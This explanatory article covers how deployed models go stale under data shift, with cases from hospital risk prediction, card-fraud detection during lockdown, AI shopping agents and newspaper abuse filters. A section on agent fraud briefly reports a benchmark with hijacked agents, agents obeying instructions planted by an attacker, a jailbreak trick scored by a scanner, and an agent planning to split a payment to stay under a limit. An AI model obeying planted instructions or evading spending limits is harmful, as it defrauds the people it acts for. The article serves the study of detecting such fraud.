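Duckworth and colleagues dropped the sign of each value and converted it to a share of the patient's total. In the example, breathing would get 56% and arrival 44%. Without this step, the values would have grown during the pandemic simply because the predicted risks were higher. They then averaged each input's share by week.

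Means of arrival gained weight and kept it throughout the first wave, because walk-in patients had stayed away. Breathing rate also gained weight, probably because staff were recording vital signs for many more patients to assess their risk of COVID-19. The reason for the visit lost weight. The hospital's software had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff often entered something vague such as "unwell adult". They put more informative details, such as low blood oxygen, in a different field, which gained weight as a result. The hospital later added a COVID-19 category, but the old model would have treated that entry as missing.

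A SHAP value measures only how far an input moves the prediction, and the prediction may be wrong. If ambulance patients had suddenly become no more likely than others to need a bed, the model would have kept adding the same points for arriving by ambulance, and a chart of SHAP values would have looked the same.

Duckworth and colleagues suggest combining the chart with accuracy figures. They argue that if accuracy falls while the SHAP values stay flat, the link between signs and outcomes must have changed, which is concept drift. This is a useful rule of thumb, although weekly averages can stay flat while the combinations of symptoms behind them change. Applying it also requires knowing the outcomes. In Southampton, accuracy and SHAP values changed together, so the rule could not show whether concept drift had occurred, and Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot formally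 detect it.

There is good reason to suspect some, because doctors decide whom to admit. A hospital trying to keep beds free may send home a patient it would have admitted in February. The model's prediction would then count as a false alarm, even if that patient was just as ill as patients admitted in February.

The researchers also noticed that the weight of breathing rate peaked in December 2019, around the start of the flu season, and again in March 2020. They propose using this weight as an early warning of respiratory disease in the region. The data cover only one flu season and one pandemic, so it is impossible to know how often the signal would give a false alarm.

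### Looking for change without outcomes

Hospital staff know within a day or so whether a patient has been admitted, but other outcomes take longer. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) set out to detect harmful shifts without waiting for those outcomes. They used records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their neural network uses 91 inputs, such as laboratory results, transfusions and imaging reports, to predict once a day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on patients from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020.

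To detect a change, the Toronto team first reduced each patient's 91 inputs to a single number, the model's predicted risk of death. Comparing all the inputs before and after would have been more direct, but statistical tests get weaker as the number of inputs grows. The team took the reduction from a method called the black-box shift estimator, which doesn't depend on how the model works internally.

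Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) introduced the method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the same model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, so the patient population must have changed. They suspect that the true rate is even higher than 5%, because a classifier "trained under an obsolete prior" tends to underestimate the disease in uncertain cases.

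The estimator calculates the new base rate from the model's predictions and its known error rates, much like the older method Saerens and colleagues described. Lipton and colleagues also proved that the mix of predictions changes if and only if the base rate does, provided that sick and healthy patients each look as they did before and the predictions carry some information about who is sick. This holds even if the model is biased or fairly inaccurate.

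In Toronto, the researchers used the outputs only to detect a change, not to estimate a new death rate. Nobody could assume in 2020 that dying patients resembled earlier ones, so an alarm might mean that deaths had become more common, that the patients had changed in some other way, or both.

### Comparing two groups of scores

Once each patient is a single score, the detector needs to judge whether recent scores differ from old ones. Comparing averages isn't enough, because a ward with only middling risks can have the same average as one split between very low and very high risks. Subasri and colleagues used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which responds to any difference in how the scores are spread. In its squared form, it is:

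MMD² = average similarity of two old scores + average similarity of two new scores − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new score

In the version that Rabanser and colleagues tested, similarity is 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. If the old and new patients are alike, an old score resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the terms roughly cancel. If two old patients scored 0.1 and 0.2 and two new ones scored 0.6 and 0.7, the result would be about 0.81.

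To test whether a result could be due to chance, one can randomly reassign the patients to the "old" and "new" groups and recalculate the MMD many times. The p-value is the share of reassignments that give an MMD at least as large as the real one. Four patients can be divided into an old pair and a new pair in six ways, and two of those reproduce the original split, so the p-value can't be lower than one third, however different the new patients are. The Toronto detector worked best with 1,000 hospital stays per test.

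The researchers chose this combination after trying several others on artificial changes, such as adding random noise to the records or swapping inputs. Rabanser and colleagues had also found that a trained model's outputs made the best summary, but they tested this on pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects.

### A shift in April 2020

Subasri and colleagues first compared patients from the whole pandemic period with earlier patients and found no significant shift. They then compared the earlier patients with those from a 14-day window, which they moved forward one day at a time. The detector found a shift in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown. The first comparison most likely missed this shift because patients from quieter months outnumbered those from April.

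A short window also has drawbacks, because it contains fewer patients and moving it daily means repeating the test every day. The simulation covered 18 months, or more than 500 windows. If a hospital treats any p-value below 0.01 as an alarm, it should expect about five alarms over that time even if nothing changes. These alarms would probably cluster, because neighbouring windows share most of their patients.

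The detector also reacted to changes unrelated to a new disease. At one hospital, it found shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP (used to diagnose heart failure) and D-dimer (used to rule out blood clots). The model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease around each change, and by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system around the BNP change.

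Two other hospitals switched to the more sensitive troponin test in 2015, the sort of change Finlayson and colleagues had warned about, but the detector found nothing. Perhaps the model gave troponin little weight and the switch did no harm. But the detector receives only the model's final scores, so it could also have missed changes in some patients' scores that cancelled out across the ward.

Even when the detector finds a shift, it can be hard to tell whether the change is good or bad. When the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure closely related to average precision, fell by 0.26. A lower death rate among the younger patients could cause that fall by itself, just as the higher admission rate in Southampton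 caused a rise.

### Retraining after an alarm

The Toronto team also tested whether an alarm is a good time to update the model. They compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining whenever the detector found a shift, using either recent patients or all patients to date. Retraining after a detected shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Training on all recent hospital stays also worked better than training only on those the model had predicted correctly or had flagged as likely deaths.

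The best threshold for an alarm was a p-value of 0.01. The paper reports the best results with updates every 120 days using data from the previous 60 days, but its methods list update intervals of only 7 to 60 days. The two numbers may have been swapped.

Training for too long at each update caused *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned from older data as it adapts to new data. It also caused overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples. Both are serious risks after an event like the first wave, because a model that adapts too closely to the patients of April 2020 may do badly when the usual patients return.

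Subasri and colleagues report that, during the pandemic, retraining after shifts raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model alone. This number is very hard to believe, because an AUROC can't exceed 1 and the old model would therefore have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Before any updating, the paper's AUROCs for different patient groups are mostly between 0.75 and 0.87. If the updated model also scored 0.87, the old one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The Southampton model lost only 0.03 in the same pandemic. The true figure might be 0.04, which is what the Toronto team gained by training on all seven hospitals together, but that is a guess. Retraining may well have helped, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

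A hospital can detect the change without outcomes, but it still needs them to retrain the model. It has to know which of the new patients died, and that can take up to two weeks after each prediction. In April 2020, a hospital with this detector might have learned within days that its patients had changed, but it would have needed several more weeks to collect enough outcomes for an update. In the meantime, it would have had to choose between trusting the old model and switching it off.

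### Whether shifts predict worse performance

Hospitals could act on every alarm if a change in the inputs usually meant that a model was about to get worse. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) looked for this link in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*. They used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 at the Boston hospital whose records Guo and colleagues had also studied. For each year, they trained models to predict death in hospital, then tested every model on every year.

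The years fell into two groups by their inputs, with a break around 2014, and model performance split them at nearly the same point. Models generally did well on years from their own side of the break and worse on years from the other. The death rate had stayed stable, but the coding system for diagnoses and procedures had changed when American hospitals moved from a version with about 13,000 codes to one with about 68,000. The researchers had merged the codes into broad groups to make the two versions comparable, but this didn't remove the break.

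Fernández-Narro and colleagues found that the match between the two groupings was statistically significant, with most p-values at 0.02 or 0.03. They describe input shifts as a possible early indicator of changes in performance. The evidence is weak because the twelve years contain only one big change, and anything else that changed at the hospital around 2014 would have matched the models' performance equally well. The anonymised records also leave each admission's date uncertain by up to a year, so the study can't show whether a warning would have come early enough to be useful.

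Models at other hospitals declined little or not at all during the pandemic. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports on a model that helps doctors decide when to order blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. Between October 2021 and September 2022, 328 of its cases involved COVID-19, a disease absent from its training data. The model's AUROC averaged 0.78, in line with the original tests, and the researchers found no sign of decline.

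Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. None of the AUROCs changed significantly from year to year. The researchers also report no surge in alerts during the pandemic, unlike the one at Michigan. But the sepsis model at one of the hospitals, in Nürtingen, was flagging more patients every year:

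| Year | Patients with sepsis | Patients flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.67% | 11.86% | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 13.12% | 0.964 |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 14.65% | 0.955 |
| 2021 | 1.66% | 17.17% | 0.956 |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the model flagged 45% more patients. Even if it had caught every case, the share of correct alerts would have fallen from 14% to less than 10%. The increase in flagged patients started before COVID-19, and the researchers think it probably happened because patients' records grew longer.

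Cabanillas Silva and colleagues argue that the model remained just as useful. They base this on its *net benefit*, which counts correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. The penalty depends on the threshold. At this model's threshold of 2.67%, about 36 false alarms cancel out one correct alert, so thousands of extra alerts hardly affect the result. That weighting might be reasonable for catching sepsis, but only if nurses respond to the last alert of a shift as carefully as to the first.

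### From changed data to a wrong prior

An alarm from the Toronto detector is good evidence that recent patients' scores differ from those of earlier patients, but it isn't evidence that the scores are wrong. If a hospital opens a ward for very frail patients, their predicted risks will be high and the detector will find a shift, but the predictions may still be accurate.

A threat prior can also go out of date without triggering the detector, as in the earlier fraud example, where the delivery-address sign stopped indicating fraud but appeared just as often. If a new disease replaced bacterial pneumonia on a ward and produced the same scores but a third as many deaths, the model would overstate the risk of death threefold and the MMD would be no larger than before. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can change while a summary of them stays the same, but they speculate that this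 is very unlikely unless someone arranges it deliberately. A new disease that resembles an old one could also cause it.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals need two separate tests, one for changes in the data and one for a loss of accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* supports this separation. In its experiments on chest X-rays from the start of the pandemic, monitoring a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in its inputs.

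Nguyen and colleagues tried to detect only harmful changes, without using outcomes, by measuring disagreement between models that all fit the training data. If these models give conflicting predictions for new patients, the training data probably offers little guidance about those patients. In tests on images and health records, the method did not flag harmless changes, but its success at detecting harmful ones varied between runs. If all the models learned the same outdated link, they would agree on the wrong predictions, so the method could miss the change.

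Checking a few carefully chosen patients may be more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second model to tell new patients from old ones, then selecting those it most confidently identifies as new. Experts determine the correct answer for these patients and compare it with the original model's prediction. If the model is often wrong about them, the change is probably harmful. A hospital in April 2020 could have done this with a few dozen charts if it had doctors available to review them.

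Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

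## Card fraud models facing lockdown shoppers and AI shopping agents

In February 2020, American Express had a new fraud model, Gen X, almost ready for release. It ran more than 1,000 decision trees in sequence to estimate the probability of fraud, using factors such as whether the customer had visited the shop in the last six months and whether the amount was unusually high. Above a certain probability, the company declines the purchase and texts the customer to ask whether they made it. The team expected to finish the release in March, according to Tech Brew's *Amex’s Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit*.

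When the lockdowns began, customers visited unfamiliar supermarkets, went from shop to shop looking for necessities and spent large sums at once. People who had always shopped in person started ordering everything from pyjamas to prescriptions online. Decision trees detect changes like these, which set off new fraud alerts. Gen X was not yet screening purchases, so the alerts presumably came from the model it was due to replace. But Gen X had also been trained on pre-lockdown purchases, so releasing it on schedule would not have solved the problem.

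The company's fraud managers responded first, with manual overrides for types of purchase that the model would have flagged under its old assumptions. Overrides take effect quickly but are crude, because exempting large supermarket purchases also exempts those made with stolen cards. Meanwhile, the modelling team decided to rebuild Gen X instead of adjusting it. They said that their cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, was so short of capacity that testing one idea could take a month. From March to September they often worked weekends, when servers were easier to get. They also added features that let the company analyse customers' replies to fraud alerts faster.

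Gen X went live for 10% of cardholders in mid-November 2020 and reached all 112 million cards in January 2021. The work should have taken about three months but took nearly a year. For the first two weeks, a director in the fraud team waited for phone staff to pass on complaints, but no crisis followed.

This account comes from the company's own staff and includes no false-alarm rate from before, during or after the lockdowns. The lack of complaints is reassuring but weak evidence, because a model that flagged too few purchases would also have caused few complaints in its first two weeks, before the bills for missed fraud arrived.

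### The missing false-alarm rate

Other companies described the same problem. In 2020, Visa's *How fraud is shifting and how to respond* warned banks that many of their tools look for out-of-pattern spending and that almost all spending had become out of pattern. It argued that the proportion of false positives therefore "inevitably spikes" and that risk scores become less effective. The reasoning is sound, but the paper gives no figures and ends by offering Visa's consulting services.

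Visa also expected more real fraud. Criminals were using the surge in online shopping to hide their tests of stolen card numbers, and fraud is more common online than in shops. If Visa was right, the base rate of fraud rose in the same weeks that the old signs of fraud became unreliable. A bank that lowered all its scores to reduce alerts might have let the new fraud through.

The payments research firm CMSPI estimated that about 20% of online purchases rejected during the pandemic were false positives, according to American Banker's *New fraud controls increased false declines online*. It found that 85% of attempted online purchases went through, compared with 97% in shops. If the other 15% were all rejected, about 3% of attempted online purchases were honest ones declined by mistake. CMSPI blames banks for tightening their controls too far. That is a different explanation from an outdated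 model, but the two are hard to separate because a bank may apply a stricter threshold to outdated scores. American Banker gives no comparable figure from before the pandemic.

No published study seems to have measured how the false-alarm rate changed when the lockdowns began. The closest evidence is from 2018, an ordinary year. Using 50 million online purchases from the payments company Worldline, Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, compared a neural network trained on 61 days of data and never updated with one retrained every day. Investigators can check only about 100 cards a day, so the researchers counted how many of the 100 riskiest cards were fraudulent. The average was 20.5 for the model that was never updated and 22.6 for the one retrained daily. This loss of about two catches a day within a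 few months gives some idea of how models age normally, but it is little evidence of what happens when most customers change their habits in the same week.

A fixed limit like Worldline's 100 cards can also make a stale prior harder to notice. American Express uses a threshold instead, so unusual shopping by honest customers produces more alerts. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ant International, which processes payments for digital wallets and shopping platforms, uses a quota and intervenes in the riskiest 0.5% of transactions. A lockdown can't raise that share, but it can change which transactions are included, so more of them may be honest purchases without any surge in alerts like the one Michigan's nurses noticed.

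### Waiting for the true answer

A card company needs to know which purchases were fraudulent to notice that its alerts have become less accurate. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured how long after the first fraud compromised cards were blocked in a working fraud detection system. Only 1% were blocked within an hour, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

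The delay arises because the system checks purchases twice. The first check runs during the payment and has about a tenth of a second, so it uses simple rules and models and stops only the most suspicious purchases. The second runs after the payment and also looks at the customer's earlier purchases. Human investigators, who are always in short supply, then have to confirm its alerts. Cardholders report some of the remaining frauds, sometimes weeks later.

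These figures are for fraud. Confirming that a purchase was genuine takes longer, because customers don't report genuine purchases to the bank. Lebichot and colleagues explain that companies wait for a set period, such as a week or a month, and then treat every unreported purchase as genuine. For a model to learn in March 2020 that a large first order from an online grocer was now usually genuine, the bank had to approve such orders and then wait the full period without receiving fraud reports about them. If the wait is shorter, more fraud is reported only after it has entered the training data as genuine purchases.

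The delay gives new kinds of fraud time to succeed, and it also keeps old assumptions about honest customers in place. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) examines whether banks could stop fraud rings, in which the same criminals make many linked purchases, by sharing confirmed cases. When banks needed one day to confirm a fraud, 78% of the rings' purchases took place before any bank had confirmed the ring. Sharing can't prevent those purchases, however good the model is. With a seven-day delay, the figure was 89%.

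Monitoring the purchases themselves is much faster. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, used card payments made in Belgian shops on 92 days in the spring of 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a model to predict which day a payment came from. High accuracy meant that shopping had differed between the two days. The days fell into four groups: working days, Saturdays (with most Fridays), Sundays and public holidays, and school holidays.

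A bank using this method would probably have noticed the lockdown on its first day. But shopping on an ordinary Sunday differs strongly from shopping on a Monday, so the bank would first need to know how much variation is normal. It would also have the same problem as the hospitals in Toronto, because a change in what people buy doesn't show whether the risk has changed. Lucas and colleagues note that fraud teams mostly discover concept drift passively, when errors increase, so they still have to wait to learn which transactions were fraudulent.

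Later purchases on the same card can provide an earlier clue. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues found that more than 90% of cards were used again within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% at least three more times. They trained a neural network to classify each purchase using the ones before and after it, and it detected fraud better than networks that used only earlier purchases. In their example, a customer's first payment abroad looks suspicious, but several more from the same area suggest a holiday. Similarly, a family's first online grocery order in March 2020 might have become less suspicious after a second and a third, but this helps only if the company lets the first order through.

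Learning from fewer confirmed cases can also shorten the wait. Han and colleagues first trained a model on 24.5 million payment histories without any fraud labels, so it learned how people normally use cards and devices. They then trained it on labels from one wallet business. With 76 confirmed frauds, it did better than the same kind of model trained from scratch on all 732. After a sudden change in habits, a company could collect 76 new cases much sooner than 732. But the advantage might be smaller then, because the unlabelled histories would mostly describe how people shopped before the change.

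Daily updates carry a risk even once the answers arrive. Lebichot and colleagues found that data from certain days could worsen a regularly updated network's predictions long afterwards. When they updated only the last layer and left the rest as it was after the first two months, the network averaged 25.0 frauds among the 100 riskiest cards, compared with 23.0 when they updated all of it. The bad days didn't affect the fixed part, and the last layer recovered from them faster. In a lockdown, though, the fixed part would still have reflected the old shopping habits.

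### What a declined purchase hides

All of this assumes the company approved the purchase. A declined purchase leaves no charge to dispute, so the selective labels described earlier can hide a stale prior almost completely.

Suppose a bank declines every purchase with a fraud risk above 20%, and its model has learned that 30% of large first orders from online grocers are fraudulent (both figures are invented). Then a lockdown begins, and many more honest customers place such orders, while the number of fraudulent ones stays the same.

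| Per week | Before the lockdown | During the lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Large first orders | 100 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent orders | 30 | 30 |
| True risk | 30% | 1.5% |
| Honest orders declined | 70 | 1,970 |

The model still gives each order a 30% risk, so the bank declines all 2,000 and receives no disputes about them, just as it received none about the 100 orders it declined each week before. If somebody counts each declined order as a prevented fraud, the model appears to be stopping 2,000 frauds a week instead of 100.

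Retraining doesn't help here. If the bank leaves declined orders out of the training data, the new model has no recent large first orders from which to learn that such orders are now safe. Labelling the declined orders as fraud would be worse, for the reason given earlier.

Asking the customer can fill some of the gap. American Express texts people whose purchases it declines, and PYMNTS's *How FIs Adapt Fraud Detection During Times Of Behavioral Upheaval* quotes a banker who calls customers' confirmations the most effective tool for learning their normal behaviour. If 500 of the 1,970 honest customers replied that the order was theirs, the bank would know that something was wrong. It would still not know the true risk, because those who didn't reply could be fraud victims who hadn't seen the message or honest customers who had given up and used another card. Online shops that decline orders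 themselves may have no trusted phone number to text.

Some companies try to estimate the missing answers instead. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) describes a method used at Meta that applies survey statistics and causal inference to estimate how many blocked payments were fraudulent. Tocker reports that the errors were acceptable in several uses. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests stand-in labels for blocked payments by replaying past data. A system using these labels caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud than a model that was never updated, compared with 15.0 points more when the system received the true labels. According to the paper, the stand-in labels can't establish whether any particular blocked payment was honest.

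Such estimates become unreliable if they depend on the outdated model. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) proposes counting each case according to the model's own probability until its true label arrives, and shows that the error in the result depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are. In the grocery example, the outdated model would estimate 600 frauds among the 2,000 declined orders, when the true number is 30.

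Selective labels can also undermine checks on whether a bank treats groups of customers equally. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulates a bank that sets separate thresholds for younger and older customers so that its records show the same false-alarm rate for both. Some of the labels in those records are wrong, so the true rates can differ from the recorded ones. The paper recommends dealing with selective labels before trying to guarantee fairness.

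### Letting some flagged purchases through

The remedy mentioned earlier, approving a small share of purchases regardless of score, would expose this error. Suppose the bank in the example approves a random 2% of the large grocery orders, which is 40 orders a week during the lockdown. If the old fraud risk of 30% still held, about 12 of them would be fraudulent. At the true risk of 1.5%, there would probably be none or one. The chance of finding at most one at the old risk is less than one in 80,000, so a single week's sample is enough to show that the model is wrong.

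The bank can also train on the sample. Each approved order represents 50 flagged ones, so the bank gives it 50 times the usual weight. This restores the 2,000 orders to the training data with roughly the right share of frauds.

The audit would let through 2% of the 30 weekly frauds, or about three every five weeks. At $200 each, the bank would lose around $120 a week. This is a small loss compared with turning away nearly 2,000 honest customers, but the bank would pay it every week, including in years when nothing changes. Before the lockdown, the same 2% would have produced only two audited orders a week and hardly any information. The audit also doesn't remove the verification delay. If disputes take four weeks to arrive, the bank will have declined more than 9,000 honest orders by the time it can judge the first week's sample.

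A bank can reduce the cost by choosing the sample more carefully. Tax and colleagues point to methods developed for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler must decide when to try an unfamiliar slot machine and when to stay with the best one so far. A bank using these methods would tend to approve purchases that would cost little if fraudulent, or about which the model is especially uncertain. But a stale model may be highly confident in its wrong predictions, so a bank that samples only uncertain purchases could miss those errors.

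Checks also use up investigators' limited time. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) simulated a team that could check 100 cards a day. Using five of those checks on random purchases gave worse results than using all 100 on the riskiest. About 0.13% of cards in the data were fraudulent, so five random checks a day would find a fraud roughly once every five months. This experiment sampled from all purchases, most of which nobody suspected. Auditing only flagged purchases, as in the grocery example, reveals much more about false alarms for the same effort.

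Carcillo and colleagues got better results by labelling 1,000 random purchases as genuine each day without checking them. About 0.2% of purchases were fraudulent, so this mislabelled around two a day, but it improved the precision of the top 100 alerts by 5.84%. The same method might have given a fraud model examples of lockdown shopping within a day, without waiting for disputes, although the researchers did not test it on a sudden change.

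How many audits are enough depends on how quickly the world might be changing. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits alone can't guarantee anything about today's risk, since recent purchases without answers could all be honest or all be fraudulent. A company has to assume some limit on how fast the risk can change. Deng therefore proposes this test for letting a model act without human review:

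upper estimate of the audited error rate + assumed change per day × average age of the audits ≤ highest acceptable error rate

For example, suppose a company accepts 5% errors among automatic declines, its audits support an upper estimate of 3%, and it assumes the rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points a day. If the audits are 14 days old on average, the estimate plus the possible change is 4.4%, and the model may continue. At 30 days, the total is 6%, and people have to take over. A lockdown would break the assumption about daily change. With 14-day-old audits, the company could pass the test with an upper estimate of up to 3.6%, but if errors were growing by 0.5 points a day, the true error rate could be as high as 10.6%.

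Deng tested this on three public datasets of financial crime, using simulated audits and optimistically assuming that the risk doesn't change. The model could handle 67% to 84% of cases alone, depending on the dataset. With too few audits, it took longer before the model was allowed to act, while too many created more work for the analysts than the automation saved.

### Shopping agents and bot filters

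In 2025 and 2026, the unfamiliar customers were often AI shopping agents. These are programs, usually built on a language model, that search for products and can pay for them on someone's behalf. Before an agent reaches the fraud model at checkout, it has to get past the shop's bot filter, which is meant to distinguish people from automated visitors. A shopping agent may click faster than a person could and fill in forms without moving a mouse, which are both common signs of a bot.

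Machine-like behaviour was once a reasonable warning sign. In 2020, Visa advised banks to look out for payment requests arriving at regular intervals, such as one every few seconds from the same source, because criminals use programs to test long lists of card numbers. When very few honest customers shopped through software, blocking such traffic cost a shop almost nothing. As more honest customers do so, the same signs become weaker evidence of fraud. This is concept drift, similar to the change during lockdown, except that the new shoppers arrive gradually and the old attackers are still there.

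Ogunsusi, who works in credit and fraud risk at American Express, argues in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) that most fraud models at checkout were designed for purchases that a person starts directly, and that this assumption may no longer be sufficient. If a model compares each purchase with the customer's usual device, hours and shops, an agent's first purchase could look like one made with a stolen card.

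It is unclear how many honest sales this prevents, and no independent measurement seems to be available. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell bot filters, payment services or ways to identify agents, all of which benefit if shops think the losses are large. A shop could run the same kind of audit as a bank, by letting a random share of the agents it would otherwise block reach the checkout and counting the completed orders and later disputes. The audit would still miss customers who had already stopped sending their agents there.

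### How agents identify themselves

Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard want agents to identify themselves so that shops no longer have to guess from their behaviour. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites from attacks, supports a method called Web Bot Auth. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs its requests to websites with the secret key, and the websites check the signature with the public key. Other programs can copy the agent's name but can't produce its signature without the secret key. Each signature also expires, which limits how long a thief could reuse a recorded one.

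Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and announced in October 2025, builds on this method. The agent sends the shop a signed message that shows whether it is browsing or trying to pay. Each message is valid only at the shop it was made for. The agent can also send information that helps the shop recognise an existing customer.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them payment tokens that stand in for the customer's card number. Because each token is linked to a particular agent, the bank can see that an agent made the purchase and can apply limits the customer has agreed to.

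These schemes give a shop a new and much better signal, but they don't change what its filter has already learned. Someone has to set the filter to check the signature before the clicking speed. Honest agents whose makers haven't joined a scheme will still look like bots. The fraud model also starts with no history of signed purchases, so it can't learn how risky they are until disputes come in. A signature also shows who runs the agent, but it doesn't show whether the purchase is honest.

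### The fraud that agents bring

Shops and banks also have reasons to remain suspicious. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, September 2026) is a benchmark of 20 kinds of fraud involving agents that spend money, including payments split to stay below a limit, agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker, and sellers that charge an agent more than the quoted price. The researchers set their detectors to flag at most 10% of honest sessions. In the test, the detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions and did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud.

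One of the eight was a control that no detector could have caught, in which a seller takes the full price and delivers a cheaper version of the service. The detectors' failure on overcharging is more revealing. They flagged only 3% of cases in which sellers took 15% to 70% more than the quoted price. About one in seven honest purchases in the benchmark also cost at least 15% more than quoted, so catching more of the overcharging would have meant refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate purchases.

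Checking identities would not have helped, because the overcharging seller is who it claims to be. The detectors did catch every case of an agent using a false identity, which takes only a simple comparison. Ogunsusi found a similar contrast in a simulation, where a system that combined a fraud model with checks on agents' permissions caught 99.7% of impersonated agents but only 72% of compromised ones, which are genuine agents that an attacker has taken over. Signed requests should therefore work well against impostors but much less well against agents that somebody has tricked or hijacked.

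The benchmark also includes Garak, a widely used security scanner with an outdated threat model. Garak is designed to detect attempts to make a language model ignore its rules, and it worked as designed when Srivastava and Paul tested it. It gave the maximum score of one to a well-known trick for disabling a model's restrictions. It gave a score of zero to a different kind of threat, an agent's stated plan to split a payment into three to stay under a limit.

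None of this shows how common agent fraud is. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, which publishes its own tools for detecting such fraud. They generated the sessions artificially, based on 1,068 real payments by only six agents, one of which made more than 80% of the payments. Each kind of fraud had between 23 and 46 test cases, so the individual detection rates could easily be off by almost 20 percentage points. Some of the frauds are also irrelevant to a shop's bot filter. If a dishonest seller overcharges an agent, the victim is the agent's owner, and honest shops gain nothing by turning agents away.

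The median payment in the benchmark was also only $0.007, so if a human check costs $1, it costs about 143 times as much as the payment. Srivastava and Paul conclude that people can review an agent once enough suspicious activity has built up, but not individual payments. This problem disappears for ordinary shopping, where purchases cost dollars. But losing human review of very small payments removes one of the main ways to find out which ones were fraudulent, so a wrong assumption about agents could last even longer than one about people.

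Banks can reverse card payments, which is useful but also gives dishonest customers an opportunity. Srivastava and Paul expect that the cheapest attack will be to let an agent buy something and then claim that it acted without permission. At present nothing records what the customer allowed the agent to do, so no one can disprove the claim. If the bank accepts it, an authorized purchase enters the training data as confirmed fraud.

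## Abuse filters trained on older comments

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) measures how quickly an abuse filter goes out of date, using comment records from one of Germany's largest newspapers. Moderators there read every comment before publication, so the records include a human decision on each one, even those that readers never see. A bank has no equivalent record for the purchases it declines, because it never learns whether they were honest.

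Readers submitted the 256,173 comments between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators rejected 16,850 of them, or 6.6%, for reasons such as racism or sexism. The researchers discarded accepted comments at random until the two groups were the same size. They described each comment by its use of the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, then used a program to search for the best combination of standard classifiers.

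### Random and time-ordered tests

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random share of their data and train it on the rest. With 20 months of comments, this puts every month in both the training and test sets. A classifier tested on a comment about the lockdown in April 2020 has then already trained on other comments from that month, along with the moderators' verdicts. In real use, a newspaper's filter has to judge comments written after its training data. A time-ordered split imitates this by training only on earlier comments and testing only on later ones.

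Justen and colleagues trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period. They tested both on the same unseen comments from the last eight months. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision with recall (the share of abuse that the classifier catches).

| Month tested | Trained on first year | Trained on whole period | Gap |
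|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

Over all eight months, the scores were 0.590 and 0.632. The gap widened most in March, when the pandemic became the dominant topic in the comments. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the test comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April. "Maskenpflicht" (mask requirement) and "Hamsterkauf" (panic buying) were also new, so the older classifier had learned nothing about these words.

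The second classifier's score also fell, so the later comments may have been harder to judge. But only a third of its training comments came from the test months, so it was partly out of date too. The gap between the two classifiers therefore probably understates the effect of ageing.

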